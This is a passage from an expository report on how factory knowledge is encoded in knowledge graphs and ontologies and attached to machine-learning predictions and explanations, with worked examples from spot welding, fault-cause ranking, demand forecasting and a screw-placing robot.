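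Apak observed that operators could react badly even to warnings that seemed correct if the warnings disrupted production or didn't fit the situation on the shop floor. They judged a recommendation partly by whether they could carry it out. This fits the case for domain context, because whether they can carry it out depends on facts about the line that a sensor reading may not contain.

A proper test would need many more people, but recruiting them is feasible. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared four levels of operator support in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with 23 participants in each group. A press-line experiment of that size could give one group an alarm, another the alarm and a recommended action, and a third both of these plus the alarm's cause and the recent maintenance history. The researchers should make some of the recommendations wrong and count how often the operators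 in each group notice.

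## How is factory knowledge written down for a computer, and what does that take?

Software can show a technician the cause of an alarm and the recent maintenance history only if it can find those facts. *On A Semantic Model and Knowledge Graph Based Approach to Enable Transparency* (Bischof, Filtz and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in die casting, where machines force molten metal into moulds. Process data sit in machine controllers and proprietary storage, while expert knowledge is in documents, control programs or the heads of experienced staff. A knowledge graph combines these facts in one simple form.

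### A graph for one weld

The basic unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose that an hour before the narrow weld, a colleague dressed the electrode tips (ground them back into shape) and forgot to reset the wear counter. With invented names, the relevant facts are:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| gun 7 | made | weld 4711 |
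| gun 7 | has electrodes | tips 31 |
| dressing 88 | restored | tips 31 |
| dressing 88 | ended at | 13:15 |
| dressing 88 | is a | tip dressing |
| technician | may perform | tip dressing |
| process engineer | may perform | current change |

The triples form a graph because they share members. Gun 7 connects the weld to the tips, and the tips connect the gun to the dressing. The ontology lists the kinds of things the graph can contain, such as guns, welds and dressings, and the possible relations between them.

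To find out when someone last dressed the tips that made this weld, software can run a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs. In simplified form:

```
SELECT ?time WHERE {
  ?gun       made           weld-4711 .
  ?gun       hasElectrodes  ?tips .
  ?dressing  restored       ?tips .
  ?dressing  endedAt        ?time .
} ORDER BY DESC(?time) LIMIT 1
```

Each line inside the braces is a triple in which the words with question marks are gaps. The software looks for values that make all four lines true at once, here gun 7, tips 31, dressing 88 and 13:15. The last line keeps only the most recent time. Technicians would not have to write this themselves. *Enhancing Manufacturing Knowledge Access with LLMs and Context-aware Prompting* (Monka, Grangel-González and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of helping a language model turn plain questions into SPARQL for a Bosch production-line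 graph.

An ontology also lets software infer facts that nobody entered. If the ontology states that every tip dressing is a maintenance event, the software can infer that dressing 88 is one. A process engineer who searches for all maintenance on gun 7 will then find it, even though the colleague never used the word "maintenance". To infer that the wear reading is doubtful, the software needs another rule, such as "if a dressing ended after the last counter reset, treat the counter as unreliable", and someone who understands the counter has to write it.

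Missing facts are harder to handle. Software that reasons with ontologies normally treats a missing fact as unknown, not as false. If the colleague never logged the dressing, the query would return the one before it, perhaps from the previous day, and the answer would look normal. A plant can use SHACL, a separate checking language, to require an end time for every dressing. This would catch an incomplete record, but not a dressing that nobody recorded.

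### Shared vocabularies

Two plants that each invent their own terms can't easily combine their graphs. The Industrial Ontologies Foundry's *IOF Core Ontology* offers 90 general classes for industry, such as "manufacturing process" and "piece of equipment". More specialised ontologies build on these, and a company can add its own terms below them.

Some of the ontology's distinctions matter for explanations. It treats "piece of equipment" as a role, because a copper electrode is equipment in the car plant but a product in the factory that makes it. It also separates a plan from the process that carries it out. If a maintenance plan prescribed dressing the electrode tips every 500 welds and someone skipped a dressing, a graph that recorded only the plan would still show the tips as fresh.

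The Industrial Ontologies Foundry warns that a common core does not by itself make systems compatible, since companies still have to map their own data to it. They also have to keep up with changes. The Foundry's release list shows 261 classes in the second 2025 version and 999 in the third 2026 version. The second 2025 version added modules for production planning and certification (OAGi, 2026) and removed 209 entries that were in the previous version. The Foundry advises users to rerun their mappings and checks after every update.

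People at a plant may also want to describe the model itself. Inspectors wanted to know when a model was last updated, and development engineers asked whether it had enough data. ML-Schema is a vocabulary for describing models, developed by a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body. In *ML-Schema*, Publio, Esteves and colleagues (2018) describe its classes for datasets, features (inputs), algorithms, training runs, models and evaluations, and map its terms to four older vocabularies, one of which uses "generalization" for a model and another "hypothesis".

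For the weld example, the graph could record that training run 12 used the dataset "March welds", with wear count and current as features, and produced width model 3. Another triple could link the feature "wear count" to the counter on gun 7. Software could then trace the model's input to the physical counter, and from there to the dressing that makes the count wrong. ML-Schema has no terms for welding guns, so the plant has to add that link itself.

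Publio and colleagues argue that such descriptions could make models easier to interpret, but they don't test this. ML-Schema is still in use, though it can be hard to fit methods into it. *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which covers models of the forces between atoms, counts only the training procedure as an ML-Schema algorithm. Researchers in that field often don't specify the procedure, so the algorithm in many entries is just a placeholder.

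### Why Bosch's welding ontology did not fit its data

Bosch has used knowledge graphs for spot welding, the process in the weld example. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Query-based Industrial Analytics over Knowledge Graphs with Ontology Reshaping*, worked with data from a German factory with 27 spot-welding machines. The data contained 4.315 million records with 176 attributes, or columns, but covered only 1,000 welds. That is more than 4,000 records per weld, presumably because sensors take many readings during each one.

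Welding experts wrote an ontology for this process with 206 classes, 203 relations between things, and 191 relations between a thing and a value, such as a number or a name. Bosch's staff then matched each column in the data to a term in the ontology.

*Towards Ontology Reshaping for KG Generation with User-in-the-Loop* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an ontology that represented welding correctly but did not match the way the factory stored its data. In the experts' ontology, a weld runs under a software system, the system has a measurement module, the module measures a current curve, and the curve has a mean value. The factory's data lists a mean current for each weld but has no columns for the module or the curve, so software that follows the ontology has to create dummy nodes that contain no data.

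The long path can also mix up the welds, because one software system controls a large group of them. If welds 1 and 2 share a system and have mean currents of 8.1 and 7.6 kA (invented values), a query that starts at weld 1 and passes through the system will reach both values, and the user can't tell which belongs to weld 1.

The ontology reshaping algorithm produces a smaller ontology to suit the data. The user first names the most important class, in this case the welding operation. The algorithm adds the classes that correspond to tables in the data, then looks for columns with "ID" or "NAME" in their titles. A column called WeldingMachineName, for instance, suggests that the welding machine should be its own class. The other columns become properties.

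Next, the algorithm connects the classes it has kept. If the experts' ontology directly relates two classes, the algorithm copies that relation. If the ontology connects them only indirectly, the algorithm follows the user's instructions or, if the user gave none, links both classes to the welding operation. It also links any remaining classes to the welding operation. In the result, each weld is linked to its mean current without dummy nodes in between.

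Zhou and colleagues tested the algorithm on an earlier, 147-class version of the ontology. For data with 60 columns, it cut the time to build the graph from 837 to 128 seconds. They describe the method as seven to eight times faster, but their reported times give factors between 6.4 and 7.3. Both graphs covered all of the data.

Zheng and colleagues counted the links that each of 729 queries had to follow. The queries listed data, summarised it or looked for abnormal welds. With 20 columns, the average fell from 4.2 links to 2.3. With 120 columns, it fell only from 4.3 to 3.1, so the benefit may be smaller still for all 176. Shorter queries should be easier to write, but the study didn't measure whether engineers wrote them faster or made fewer mistakes.

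Reshaping can also remove information that an explanation needs. If the current readings start to drift, a technician may need to know which measurement module produced them, but the smaller ontology omits the module. Zhou and colleagues intend the two versions to serve different purposes, so a plant could keep the experts' version for questions like this. It would then have to maintain both.

### Scale

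A car body can have up to 6,000 spot welds, according to Rincon-Yanez, Gad-Elrab and colleagues (2023) in *Addressing the Scalability Bottleneck of Semantic Technologies at Bosch*. Decisions, such as whether to adjust a machine when weld quality drops, have to keep pace with production. Bosch found no off-the-shelf software that met its needs for speed, security and volume. Its staff recommend combining graphs with relational databases, which store data in tables and process it faster, but they give no measurements.

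*Scaling Data Science Solutions with Semantics and Machine Learning* (Zhou, Nikolov and colleagues, 2023) reports that a factory with 45 welding machines makes about 1.9 million welds a month, which produce roughly 243 GB of data. Bosch collects such data from at least four locations and three car manufacturers, and the same quantity may have different names or sampling rates across these sources, or be missing from some. With the ontology, engineers can map every source to one set of names.

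The company's solution, SemCloud, splits the data by welding machine and processes the pieces in parallel on several computers. Splitting the data this way relies on domain knowledge, because it works only if the quality of one machine's welds hardly depends on the other machines. SemCloud then uses rules to configure settings such as the amount of memory, so welding experts can use the system without help from cloud specialists.

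In a test with 3.1 million welds, simulated because the real records were confidential, SemCloud cut processing time and memory use by about 50% but used slightly more total processor capacity. The old system ran on one computer and SemCloud ran on a cluster of seven, so much of the gain probably came from the extra computers. The test shows that Bosch can prepare welding data faster, but not how much the ontology contributed.

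Work from 2026 suggests that scale is still a problem. *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads* (2026) joined 11 manufacturing systems through one ontology and found that SHACL checks were the main performance bottleneck. Its software found all 65 signals in a test without error, but the same team had designed the test, the data and the search method. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) also used 11 simulated systems, and acknowledges that they lacked the noise, missing values and changing formats of real ones. In a real plant, software must also recognize when two systems describe the same thing, such as one batch of parts with two numbers. A mistake could attach the wrong maintenance history to a machine.

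### Getting knowledge out of people's heads

Experts have to agree on which factory knowledge to write down before a computer can use it. *Semantic Data Management in Data Lakes* (2023) reports that twelve people took several weeks to build Bosch's ontology for circuit-board assembly. Only four were ontology specialists. The others included a line engineer, two line managers and a process expert, people a plant also needs to run production.

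Much of what experienced staff know is tacit, meaning they use it without having put it into words. In the die-casting project, Bischof and colleagues held workshops where experts traced each quality problem to its causes by repeatedly asking why. The experts attached known countermeasures to the causes and, where sensor data existed, defined a measurement that would reveal the failure. The resulting graph is designed to lead from a sensor reading to a suspected fault, such as pores in a casting, and then to a recommended action.

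The plant already had documents about failures and their causes, but the researchers needed an expert to explain them. They acknowledge that the approach takes considerable manual effort and that old machines are hard to connect. At the time of the paper, staff were getting daily reports of sensor readings, but the researchers had not yet implemented the automatic reasoning about causes or evaluated the system in production.

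### Assistants that collect workers' knowledge

A plant might avoid the workshops by letting operators record what they know as they work. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues tried this over two years at two European detergent factories (*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, 2024). They began with a researcher playing a voice assistant and ended with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a now-old language model. The study analyses 251 comments from 40 operators and managers, though it appears to count some people again when they returned for a later phase.

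One participant said a few hours a week went on problems someone had already solved. Some solutions weren't in any manual, such as pouring water over a canister to get it moving again after the line stopped. Participants expected new operators to benefit most from the assistants. But most tests of the later versions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the study didn't measure whether the assistants saved any time.

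Operators and managers disagreed about what to record. Managers wanted detailed entries and a single best practice for everyone, but operators wanted to enter as little as possible. Some operators doubted that a best practice existed, since they adjust the line to each product and the day's conditions. Managers also suspected some operators of hiding knowledge to protect their position, while some operators said they already shared enough or had no time to write reports.

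The risks they named included the following:

- **Wrong advice.** One manager warned that inadequate answers could endanger safety, which is a serious concern in a detergent factory. Another participant thought it possible, though unlikely, that someone would enter falsehoods on purpose.
- **Outdated or conflicting entries.** Machines and products change, and an operator said that keeping earlier systems up to date took more hours than the staff had. The factory's standard instructions dated from 2003 or 2004. Participants also asked how the assistant would present entries that contradicted each other.
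- **Surveillance.** Cameras tracked operators' positions as anonymous stick figures so that the assistant could suggest relevant answers. The workers' council had approved them, but an operator covered one with a sticker. The researchers took this as a refusal and switched the tracking off, despite pressure from management to repair it.

Managers wanted an expert operator to approve every new entry, which can catch some errors but doesn't help when the underlying record is false. One operator said that colleagues often turned over their maintenance cards to mark a task as finished when they hadn't done it. A knowledge graph that imported those cards would include maintenance that never happened, and an explanation based on it could wrongly reassure a technician about worn tips.

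Better records can also disadvantage the people who supply them. Kernan Freire and colleagues observed that when managers asked about a slow shift, operators explained it by pointing to the poor quality of production data. They caution that operators may resist a system that gives managers more accurate data. A plant that wants people to record maintenance honestly may therefore have to limit who can see the records.

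### Building the graph with language models

Language models can read manuals and reports and propose triples, which could save much of the experts' time. *From Prompt to Graph* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this for metal casting, using 30 paragraphs in which people had marked 481 relations. Precision is the share of the model's relations that were correct, and recall is the share of the marked relations that it found.

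| Method | Relations proposed | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 36 | about 29 | 79.5% | not measured |
| Instructions with 16 similar examples | 424 | 271 | 63.9% | 56.3% |
| Model with further training on casting texts | 407 | 353 | 86.7% | 73.4% |

All three used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so current models may do better. In one error, the text stated that cast iron may lack mechanical strength, and the trained model recorded that cast iron "has property" mechanical strength. Liu and colleagues say such errors often preserved the meaning, but this one reversed it. Experts reviewed the relations before they went into the final ontology and judged 93% of them correct.

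A reviewer can reject a wrong relation but may not notice one that the model left out. Omissions also add up, because a query needs every fact on its path. If each of the four triples in the weld query had a 73.4% chance of being in the graph, independently of the others, the chance of finding all four would be

0.734⁴ ≈ 29%.

A query that needed only two would succeed about 54% of the time, which is another reason to prefer short paths. Facts that come straight from a machine controller, such as which gun made a weld, should be much more complete than facts from text.

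Error rates vary widely with the task. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) found that only 2.4% of 6,014 triples a model had extracted from general research material were not properly supported by the source. That figure doesn't include facts the model missed. In *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026), which uses a maintenance graph built from records of how equipment fails, support was about 77% for descriptions but below 10% for links to samples and examples.

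Proposing new links is riskier than copying facts from a text. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), experts reviewed 429 links that a model suggested between scientific ontologies and rejected about 20%. The model also wrote justifications for its links, and some of the wrong ones sounded scientifically plausible. A plant manager who approved links by reading the justifications could let such errors through.

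Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, used language models as reviewers. On scientific texts, attaching each triple to its source hardly changed the quality of the graph (F1 rose from 0.106 to 0.107). A single reviewing model raised F1 to 0.143, and reviewers that each specialised in one subject raised it to 0.156. These scores are low partly because a triple had to match the reference exactly. The system also records who is responsible for each fact, its supporting evidence and why a reviewer accepted it. In the welding plant, such a record could help staff decide whether to trust the counter or the maintenance log when the two conflict.

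The time savings are clearest when software can check a language model's suggestions against existing data. Thales Alenia Space, which builds satellites, needed to know which electronic components had already passed qualification tests, but the information was split between two databases. In *LLM-Enhanced Semantic Data Integration of Electronic Component Qualifications in the Aerospace Domain*, De Santis, Balduini and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reconcile them. The model proposed 50 rules for merging different spellings of manufacturers' names, and experts had to refine nine of them. The experts finished in a two-hour workshop, but the researchers estimate that doing the whole job by hand would have taken several days.

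The model also extracted part numbers from free-text notes, and software checked each number against the product database. Staff handled the entries that failed the check, including the roughly 2% whose notes contained no part number. This took a few hours instead of an estimated several weeks. People still designed the ontology and connected it to the databases. The check was possible because the company already had a list of its parts, but a factory has no such list for knowledge that only its operators hold.

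## How is that knowledge attached to a prediction?

A maintenance record in a knowledge graph affects a prediction or its explanation only when software uses it. Engineers can use recorded knowledge before training, to choose and label the model's inputs. They can also build it into the calculation that produces the prediction, or leave the model unchanged and add the knowledge to the explanation afterwards. The first two approaches fit the model claim, and the third fits the content claim. Engineers can tell the approaches apart by checking whether removing the knowledge would change the prediction.

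### Before training: Bosch's shared descriptions

Before Bosch can train a welding model, its welding engineers, measurement experts and data scientists have to agree on what the data mean. *SemML* (Zhou, Svetashova and colleagues, 2021) reports that these experts often use the same words with different meanings. It also reports that communication, integrating data and adapting models to new datasets take up more than 80% of development time at many companies.

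SemML is software meant to reduce this work. Welding experts describe their process by filling in templates, which produce an ontology. Data scientists add the information they need for the machine-learning task. A user then matches each column of raw data to a term in the ontology, as in Bosch's other welding projects. The software uses these matches to determine which groups of inputs the model needs. The user picks a ready-made analysis from a catalogue, and the software trains a model on the new data.

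Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, call this kind of use reference modelling, because the ontology gives people an agreed description to work from. This is a modest version of the model claim, because the ontology defines what the inputs mean and how the software prepares them but does not stop a model from predicting that a higher current will make a weld narrower.

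Bosch also describes the analysis itself as a graph. Klironomos, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ExeKGLib*, present a tool for building these executable knowledge graphs, in which each step is a task with a method, inputs, outputs and a link to the next task. A simple graph for the weld-width model might contain these steps:

| Task | Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the data | Random split | Wear, current and measured width of past welds | Training welds and test welds |
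| Train | Linear regression | Wear, current and width of the training welds | Width model |
| Test | Linear regression | Width model; wear and current of the test welds | Predicted widths |
| Measure the error | Average percentage error | Predicted and measured widths | One number |

Users can assemble the steps by dragging boxes onto a screen, and a language model suggests which steps to use. The software then checks the resulting graph against rules written in SHACL. For example, each task must have exactly one compatible method, and a training task must have at least two inputs, one for the features and one for the correct answers. If the graph passes, the software follows the links from task to task, turns each task into Python code and runs it.

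Since the software runs the graph, the description cannot fall out of step with the analysis, as a written report can. A welding engineer who reads that the model uses wear and current can trust that it does. But the graph only describes how Bosch built the model and does not explain why the model predicted 4.0 mm for a particular weld. The checks also cover only form, so a model that predicts defects from a batch number would pass them.

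### What the welding tests measured

Klironomos and colleagues summarise an earlier test of SemML on two welding machines, with 1,998 welds from one and 3,996 from the other. Each weld had four curves measured every millisecond and 188 single values. The catalogue contained four analyses, each combining basic or advanced preparation of the inputs with either linear regression or an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. Advanced preparation worked best on both machines, with linear regression on the first (average percentage error 1.61%) and the LSTM on the second (1.94%).

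These errors are hard to judge without a simple comparison. One of Bosch's quality indicators, the Q-Value, is 1 for an ideal weld. If most welds on a line scored between 0.98 and 1.02, a program that always predicted 1 would be off by about 2% at most on those welds. The summary doesn't include such a comparison, or one between models built with and without the ontology, so the errors don't show what the recorded knowledge contributed. The 2021 paper describes a deployment on different data, 13,952 simulated welds, so the error figures may come from a separate test.

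Bosch's experts also rated the systems on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | Participants | What they rated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable knowledge graphs | 28 experts in machine learning, welding and sensors | Transparency | 4.28 |
| Executable knowledge graphs | The same 28 | Reusability | 4.87 |
| SemML | 14 data scientists, measurement experts and welding experts | Ease of communication | 4.70 |

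"Transparency" has an unusual meaning here. The score is based on statements about whether the system helped machine-learning experts support their colleagues, made basic concepts easy to grasp, or got in the way of communication. No statement covered whether people understood a particular prediction or could tell a good one from a bad one. The ratings are therefore evidence that the experts found it easier to work together on a model, which is worthwhile, but they provide little evidence about the technician at the line.

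The test with 28 experts also compared their performance with and without the system. Klironomos and colleagues report that the system helped participants finish more tasks in less time, and that people without machine-learning expertise could complete some tasks that had been impossible for them before. This is better evidence than the ratings, although the summary includes no figures.

### Inside the reasoning: fault causes from other lines

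Engineers usually carry out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) while designing a production line, to anticipate what can go wrong. For each step, they list the possible failures, their causes and effects, and often a recommended action. For example, they might list a misaligned component as the failure, a robot taught the wrong position as the cause, a failed assembly as the effect, and a review of the teaching procedure as the recommended action.

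These worksheets could help with faults on other lines, but engineers describe similar problems in different words, and the steps may come in a different order. Okazaki, Kaminishi and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines*, combined 1,213 records from 11 sets of worksheets into one knowledge graph. The work covered processes as different as chip assembly, machining and removing burrs from castings.

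GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, reads each entry and picks out any action, state, component or parameter. It matches each one to a term in a small ontology or proposes a new term. "Placing a chip" becomes the action "place" acting on the component "chip", while "chip misalignment" becomes the state "misalignment" affecting the same component. The shared component connects the two entries, even if they come from different lines. In a sample of 100 entries, the model's F1 was at least 0.94 for actions, states and components, but only 0.86 and 0.79 for parameters in the two kinds of entry tested.

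A graph neural network then learns a list of numbers for each item in the graph by combining information from the items linked to it. From these numbers, it calculates how plausible a link is between a failure and a possible cause. The researchers add a term for the order of the process:

score = *s*(failure, cause) + λ × *o*(*d*),

where *s* is the network's own score and *d* is the number of steps from the cause to the failure. The order term *o* is 1 if both occur in the same step, α*ᵈ* if the cause comes *d* steps earlier, and −1 if it comes later. With the researchers' settings of α = 0.7 and λ = 0.6, a cause in the same step gains 0.6 points and one two steps earlier gains 0.29, while one that comes after the failure loses 0.6. If the step is unknown, the cause loses 0.06.

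Okazaki and colleagues tested the method on three faults from a line that assembles pressure sensors for cars. The robot placed a chip out of line in the first, the robot failed to grip the chip in the second, and the visual inspection rejected good parts in the third. Two experienced operators listed the plausible causes, between 10 and 23 per fault, without using the worksheets. Each method then produced a ranked list of causes.

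One comparison method found the 20 failures with the most similar wording and had a language model write possible causes from them. Another used the same kind of graph network, but on the original worksheet entries, without the shared concepts or process order. The main measure, nDCG, gives more credit to correct causes near the top. A correct cause at rank *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and nDCG is the total divided by the best possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The counts in the table follow from the reported average precision.

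| Method | Correct causes in the three top-10 lists (of 30) | Correct causes in the three top-20 lists (of 60) | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording and a language model | 13 | – | 0.450 |
| Graph network on worksheet entries | 14 | 25 | 0.559 |
| Full method without process order | 20 | 25 | 0.669 |
| Full method with only this line's records | 16 | 23 | 0.610 |
| Full method | 20 | 29 | 0.719 |

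The shared concepts made the largest difference to the top-10 lists, raising the number of correct causes from 14 to 20. Process order did not change that count but added four correct causes to the top-20 lists. Records from other lines also helped, which supports the idea that worksheets contain knowledge worth reusing.

Unlike the Bosch tests, these comparisons show that the knowledge contributes to the output, because the output gets worse without it. But they cover only three faults on one line, and the gain in the top-10 lists amounts to six causes. Even the full method missed, on average, 39% of the operators' causes in its top 20.

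The lists differed in usefulness as well as in how many causes they got right. When the inspection wrongly rejected good parts, the wording-based method listed "false detection" first, which only repeats the fault. The full method started with "memory offset" and "wrong substrate type", which an operator can check.

For the misplaced chip, the full method ranked "camera misalignment" as the top cause, although that step doesn't use a camera. Okazaki and colleagues attribute this to a process description that didn't list the components in each step. The error is hard to reconcile with their table of results, which marks the top cause as correct for all three faults.

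An operator who receives such a list still can't see why one cause ranks above another, since the ranking comes from a neural network. The method retrieves only items already written in a worksheet, so it can't suggest a cause that no engineer foresaw. Okazaki and colleagues present it as an aid whose suggestions operators can accept, reject or extend. They didn't test whether it helps operators find faults faster.

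### After the prediction: one demand forecast

Many plants buy their models from a vendor and so can't change them, but they can still add domain knowledge after the model makes a prediction. Rožanec and Mladenić (2021), in *Semantic XAI for contextualized demand forecasting explanations*, added knowledge to demand forecasts in this way for a supplier to the car industry. They argue that keeping the forecast and the explanation separate lets developers improve each at its own pace.

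Their system forecast monthly demand for 56 products over three months, which gave 168 forecasts to explain. One for June (the month is invented) would go through these steps:

1. The model forecasts how many pieces customers will need and how uncertain that number is.
2. LIME ranks the model's inputs by their influence. Suppose that the top input combines gross domestic product (GDP) from three and fifteen months earlier.
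3. The knowledge graph places this input under the broader concept "economic context". The planner sees the concept instead of the formula, which the company may want to keep confidential.
4. The software searches a news archive with keywords that the researchers assigned to the input, such as "global economic outlook". It looks for events from the dates the input refers to, here March of this year and March of last year.
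5. It extracts common nouns from the news and uses them to search the EU's open data portal for datasets that might improve the model.
6. The planner sees the forecast, the main concepts, three news items, three keywords and one suggested dataset. If the planner can influence one of the factors, the screen highlights it.

Confalonieri and Guizzardi count this move from detailed inputs to broader concepts among the main uses of ontologies in explanations, because it lets a designer adjust the level of detail to the reader. But a planner who sees only "economic context", which covers GDP, unemployment and a survey of purchasing managers, can't check which figure mattered or whether it was up to date.

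Rožanec and Mladenić judged the added material themselves, rating 97% of the news items in the explanations as relevant to the model's inputs, along with 78% of the keywords but only 56% of the suggested datasets. The news was also repetitive, with only about 55 different items across the 504 slots in the 168 explanations. The most frequent was a headline about a record 32.3 million people in work.

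"Relevant" is applied loosely here. One explanation included a recommendation to use a dataset on ozone pollution for forecasting car-part demand. The researchers found that ozone forms partly from gases in car exhaust, but this gives a planner no reason to expect more or fewer orders.

### A Gaelic football manager in the forecast

In a follow-up, Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues (2022), in *Enriching Artificial Intelligence Explanations with Knowledge Fragments*, tried to match material by meaning. Software turned each input's keywords into the titles of Wikipedia articles and did the same for each news item. It then compared the two sets of titles, *A* and *B*, with the Jaccard distance:

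1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If the input had the titles "Car" and "Unemployment" and the news item had "Car", "Unemployment" and "Economy", they would share two of three titles, giving a distance of ⅓. The system prioritized news with a small distance. It also added entries from Google's knowledge graph, a large general-purpose collection of facts.

| Added material | Relevant with the earlier method | Relevant with the newer method |
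|---|---|---|
| News, first item | 97% | 95% |
| Keywords or concepts, first item | 77% | 71% |
| Suggested dataset | 56% | 68% |
| Google entry, first item | – | 76% |
| Google entries, first three | – | 46% |

The newer method suggested more relevant datasets and somewhat more varied news, but its news and keywords were slightly less relevant. Many of the irrelevant Google entries were about banks, an economist or a director at Tesla. The researchers accepted entries about car companies such as Polestar, although a company's name alone doesn't explain a forecast either.

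Somebody has to check such links by hand because the software can get them wrong. It matched the Purchasing Managers' Index, a monthly survey of business conditions, to "Manager (Gaelic games)", an article about people who run teams in Irish sports. An error in this mapping could affect every forecast that depends on the index, whereas an error in a single news item affects only one explanation.

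*Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022) summarises the project and describes the enriched explanations as highly precise, although precision was as low as 56% for datasets. By then, the system also had a voice interface and recommended possible decisions to logistics staff.

### A graph for feedback

Planners' reactions could show which explanations are useful, but only if someone records both the reactions and what the planners saw. Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues (2021), in *XAI-KG*, built a knowledge graph for this purpose. It links each forecast to the inputs that influenced it, the explanation, the recommended decisions, and the user's feedback and action. The version they tested had 80,948 nodes and 156,485 links, based on three years of shipments and a month of daily forecasts.

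A company could use such a graph to measure appropriate reliance. If it also recorded actual demand, it could count how often planners followed good forecasts and overruled bad ones, and compare the results for different explanations. However, XAI-KG didn't collect any feedback from users and filled those parts of the graph with artificial data. It therefore shows that the graph can store feedback, but it doesn't show what planners thought.

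None of the papers on these forecasts tested the explanations with planners, and such tests are uncommon for ontology-based explanations. Confalonieri and Guizzardi list evaluating how well people understand such explanations among the open challenges. There is some encouraging evidence from outside these systems. Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues note that Confalonieri and others found decision trees built to explain a model easier to understand when domain knowledge guided their construction.

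### True facts that the model did not use

The main weakness of adding context afterwards is that a fact can be true and relevant without having influenced the prediction. Rožanec and Mladenić's system fetched news items that matched the keywords of an influential input, but the forecasting model did not use those items as inputs. The 97% relevance therefore means that nearly all the news was about the right subject, not that the events affected demand or the forecast.

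This can lead to bad decisions. In an invented example, a model forecasts demand for 10,000 parts in June, and the screen shows a news item from March about a carmaker that will close a factory for the summer. The closure will reduce demand by 2,000 parts. If the model's inputs don't reflect the closure yet, the planner should lower the forecast to 8,000. But a planner who takes the news item as a reason for the forecast will assume the model has already allowed for the closure and order 2,000 parts too many.

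A planner can also make the opposite mistake. The carmaker may have already cut its planned orders, which the model does use, so the 10,000 already includes the effect of the closure. Because the screen would look the same in both cases, a planner could subtract another 2,000 and run short.

Errors can also pass unnoticed from one step to the next. The concepts and the news both depend on LIME's ranking of the inputs, which may be unstable or wrong. If LIME wrongly ranks GDP first, the system will show accurate news about GDP, and the explanation will look more convincing than a bare list of inputs. Checking whether the news matches the top-ranked inputs can't reveal this error, because the ranking is wrong.

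Searching for news by the model's influential inputs is also more likely to find events that those inputs already reflect. A planner can improve on a forecast mainly by knowing about events missing from the model's data, such as a strike or a lost customer. Rožanec and Mladenić suggest adding current news that is likely to affect future demand, which would be more useful for correcting a forecast. But the screen would have to make clear that the model didn't use this news.

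In the welding example, the most useful fact is that a colleague dressed the tips at 13:15. The model didn't use this fact. It predicted 4.0 mm from a high wear count. If the screen listed the dressing among the reasons for the prediction, the technician might conclude that the model had accounted for the fresh tips and still predicted a narrow weld, and scrap a good part. If the screen showed the dressing next to the wear count, under a separate maintenance heading, the technician could see that the count was wrong.

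## Can a language model explain predictions from a knowledge graph?

A screen with a separate maintenance heading helps only if its designers foresaw that the technician would need the maintenance history. A process engineer looking at the same narrow weld might instead ask which other models use the faulty wear count. A large language model, a program that learns to write from a huge collection of text, could answer many different questions in plain sentences, but to do so reliably it would need the relevant part of the plant's knowledge graph. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches relevant records and gives them to the language model before it writes an answer.

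The records matter because a language model can write a convincing answer without them. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on planning for computer-controlled machine tools, warns that these models routinely invent numbers and give no source for them. A graph provides recorded values that the language model can copy and a reader can trace. But the model may still retrieve the wrong facts or reason badly from them.

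### A robot that places screws

*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a robot arm that puts screws into holes at different angles. Machine-learning models use the shape of the screw and data about the arm to predict whether a placement will succeed. A language model answers people's questions about those models.

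The researchers built their graph by extending ML-Schema, the vocabulary for describing models. The graph stores the robot's tasks, the datasets, the models, the hardware and the links between them, along with the models' results and explanations of them, including Shapley values. The language model retrieves a stored explanation and puts it into words, rather than working out why a model made a prediction. If the stored explanation misdescribes the model, the answer will too.

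The system searches the graph in three steps:

1. **Choose a class.** The software sends the language model the question and a list of the kinds of things in the graph, such as "dataset" or "task", without the individual entries. The language model returns the relevant kinds. If it finds none, the software tries again with a simpler request.
2. **Choose a starting node.** A node is a single item in the graph. The language model picks the node or nodes that best match the question.
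3. **Request more facts.** The software sends what the graph contains about the starting node. The language model either requests more or replies with a codeword meaning that it has enough. The software adds each new batch of facts to the conversation and repeats the step.

The loop ends when the language model sends the codeword or when a request returns nothing new. The second rule guarantees that the loop ends even if the model never sends the codeword, because each round that continues the search must add at least one new node. A graph with *N* nodes therefore allows at most *N* such rounds.

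This guarantees that the search will finish, but it may still miss information the model needs. In the welding plant, a language model could retrieve the high wear count and send the codeword without retrieving the record of the tip dressing.

In one example, a user asked for all tasks influenced by a dataset from September 2024. The language model chose the class "dataset" and then the dataset with that name. It gathered linked facts until it could connect the dataset to a task through the models trained on it. It answered that the only such task was screw placement, which matched the answer the researchers had written by hand.

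The generated answer also said, correctly, that the models use the dataset, but it misleadingly added that they do so "to learn how to place screws correctly". According to the researchers, the models only predict whether a placement will succeed. A worker could conclude from the answer that the models control the robot, much as the Swedish operators thought their forecasting model adjusted the process.

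The question in the example is also about records, not a prediction. A developer who finds an error in the dataset would want to know which tasks it affects. A worker is more likely to ask why the robot will probably fail with the next screw, and the answer depends on the stored explanation.

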